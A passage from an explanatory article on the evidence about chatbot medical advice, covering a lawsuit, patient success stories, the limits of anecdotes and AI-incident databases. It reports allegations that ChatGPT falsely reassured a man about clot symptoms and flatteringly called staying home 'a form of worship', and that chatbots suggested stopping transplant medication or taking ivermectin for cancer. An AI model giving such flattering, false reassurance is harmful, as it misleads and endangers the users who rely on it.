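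Winters alleges that he spent months asking ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, about dizziness and unstable blood pressure (Quartz, 2026). According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him to rest in a recliner and seek professional help only after eight to ten more episodes. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* quotes a message in which ChatGPT called tenderness in his groin, a possible sign of a clot in a deep vein, "not something dangerous". Drawing on his faith, it also described his decision to stay at home as "a form of worship". On 13 July 2025, hours after one such exchange, he suffered the embolism. Doctors found clots in both lungs and said that his immobility had probably made matters worse.

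If the complaint is accurate, the advice delayed his care and also raised his risk of clots, because sitting still for long periods makes them more likely. Yarza Navarro-Schär notes that it also kept him at home when people around him were urging him to go to hospital, and she treats the case as an example of overtrust. That fits the allegations, but months of personal, flattering conversation are very different from the single short answers in the MIT study, and may create a stronger kind of trust.

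OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. It added that treating chatbots as the only explanation for people's medical decisions is an oversimplification. The company has since retired GPT-4o.

Winters accuses OpenAI of negligence and of practising medicine without authorisation. He wants damages and wants the company to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. The Next Web, citing Futurism, describes the case as the first known lawsuit seeking to hold a general-purpose chatbot liable for bad medical advice. When the case began, courts had not settled whether such a chatbot is a defective product, a negligent adviser or a tool that the user misused. No ruling or settlement is known.

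One side selected the quoted messages, and no court has yet examined the evidence. The full conversation could show whether ChatGPT ever advised him to see a doctor, and medical experts would have to judge whether an earlier visit would have prevented the embolism.

### People who say a chatbot helped them

Bethany Crystal, who runs a consulting business in New York, woke from a nap with red spots all over her legs and described them to ChatGPT. In a video quoted in the NPR story *ChatGPT saved my life* (Michigan Public, 2026), she says it told her she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk. Doctors eventually diagnosed immune thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare disorder that can leave a person with too few platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding. Crystal says she might not have reached the emergency department in time if ChatGPT had been less insistent.

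The diagnosis showed that the advice was right. It is harder to know whether the advice saved her. She might also have gone to hospital after phoning a nurse or searching the web, or simply because the spots alarmed her.

In another case, ChatGPT seems to have given better advice than a doctor. A man wrote on Reddit that his wife had developed a fever after having a cyst removed. Her doctor had said the cyst was not infected, so she wanted to wait, but ChatGPT urged them to go to the emergency department at once. She had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, according to Freethink's *Second opinions in the age of ChatGPT*. The story is medically plausible, but it comes from a social media post.

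Doctors found Lauren Bannon's thyroid cancer partly by luck, after ChatGPT suggested she might have Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder whose typical symptoms she lacked. An ultrasound then showed two small lumps in her thyroid, which proved to be cancerous, and surgeons removed the thyroid and two lymph nodes in 2025. Bannon told a news agency that without ChatGPT she would have just taken medication for rheumatoid arthritis while the cancer spread, according to Fox News' *AI has put medicine in 'hyper speed,' Dr. Marc Siegel says*. She may be right that doctors would have missed it for longer, but many small thyroid cancers grow slowly, so nobody can tell how far hers would have spread.

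More ordinary benefits rarely make the news. Burt Rosen, who has two kinds of cancer, told NPR that he uses AI to put his test results into plain English, which leaves more time at appointments to plan what to do next. When he told an AI about migraines and nausea after sleeping, it asked about his sleeping position and suggested a second pillow, and the headaches went away. Headaches of this kind can also be a sign of raised pressure in the skull, which a doctor might want to rule out in someone with cancer, and the same advice could have been harmful if that had been the cause.

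OpenAI also publishes success stories. Its *How ChatGPT helped Ben and Ashley Thompson advocate for their son Jack* (2026) describes how a Tennessee couple used ChatGPT to recognise that their son needed an urgent scan, and doctors found a tumour on his optic nerves. The company published the article two weeks after Winters sued, and has as much reason to choose its best cases as Winters's lawyers have to choose the worst messages.

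### What individual cases can show

A well-documented case can establish that a kind of harm or benefit occurs, and sometimes how. The Swiss conversation shows how a patient can get false reassurance by asking a narrow question. The metamizole case shows that a general warning may not be enough. Researchers can then test for such problems in larger groups.

Individual cases can't show how often AI medical advice harms or helps people. About 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health each day. If its answers seriously harmed one in a million of them, that would be about 40 people a day, or 14,600 a year. At a rate a thousand times lower, it would be about 15 a year. The few published cases of harm are compatible with either rate, and published cases of lives saved are also compatible with widely different rates.

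The cases that become public are also unusual. Doctors write up rare poisonings, but not patients whom a chatbot reassured and who were fine. They may also miss the chatbot's role. The man with bromism at first said that he took no medications or supplements, and the doctors treating the woman with agranulocytosis learned about the metamizole only when they took her history again. People who die after following bad advice may leave no account of it. Someone whom a chatbot sends to hospital with a minor infection is unlikely to tell a reporter.

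Doctors' impressions have a similar weakness. Darren Lebl of New York's Hospital for Special Surgery told the New York Post that about a quarter of the AI recommendations patients bring to their doctors are made up, according to VICE. He was describing patients who use AI to challenge their doctors, and people with sound advice may have less reason to do so. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, knows of a patient whom an AI advised to try ivermectin, a drug against parasites, for testicular cancer. He still expects the benefits of AI in health care to outweigh the dangers, if they don't already, he told NPR. That may be true, but a collection of cases isn't enough to establish it.

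Individual cases also can't show what would have happened without AI. The man with bromism might have found sodium bromide through a search engine, and the Swiss patient might have stayed at home, relying on his doctor's first opinion. Tens of millions of people ask AI about their health every day, so some will fall seriously ill soon after asking about a minor complaint, however good the answer was. Researchers need a comparison group to distinguish these coincidences from harm caused by AI.

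### Who counts the cases

Two public databases collect reports of harm from AI, but neither measures how common such harm is. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions and groups reports about the same event. Its *Incident 1281* covers two patients in Hyderabad. One, a kidney transplant recipient, reportedly stopped taking medication on a chatbot's suggestion and lost the kidney. The other allegedly developed a severe sodium deficiency on a zero-salt diet. The database lists both cases as one incident, so its incident count doesn't show how many patients were involved.

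The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor, which includes Tierney's case under the title *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025). The summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, presents as fact that ChatGPT's reassurance led Tierney to delay seeking care, although the story came from his own interview with a newspaper.

Both databases collect incidents and hazards, so they don't cover cases like Crystal's. No known system counts both the patients harmed by AI advice and those helped by it. OpenAI can see the conversations but usually doesn't know what happened to the patient, and the hospitals that treat these patients usually don't see the conversations. A hospital could begin to connect this information by asking every emergency department patient whether they consulted a chatbot, what it said, and whether they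 came because of its advice or despite it.
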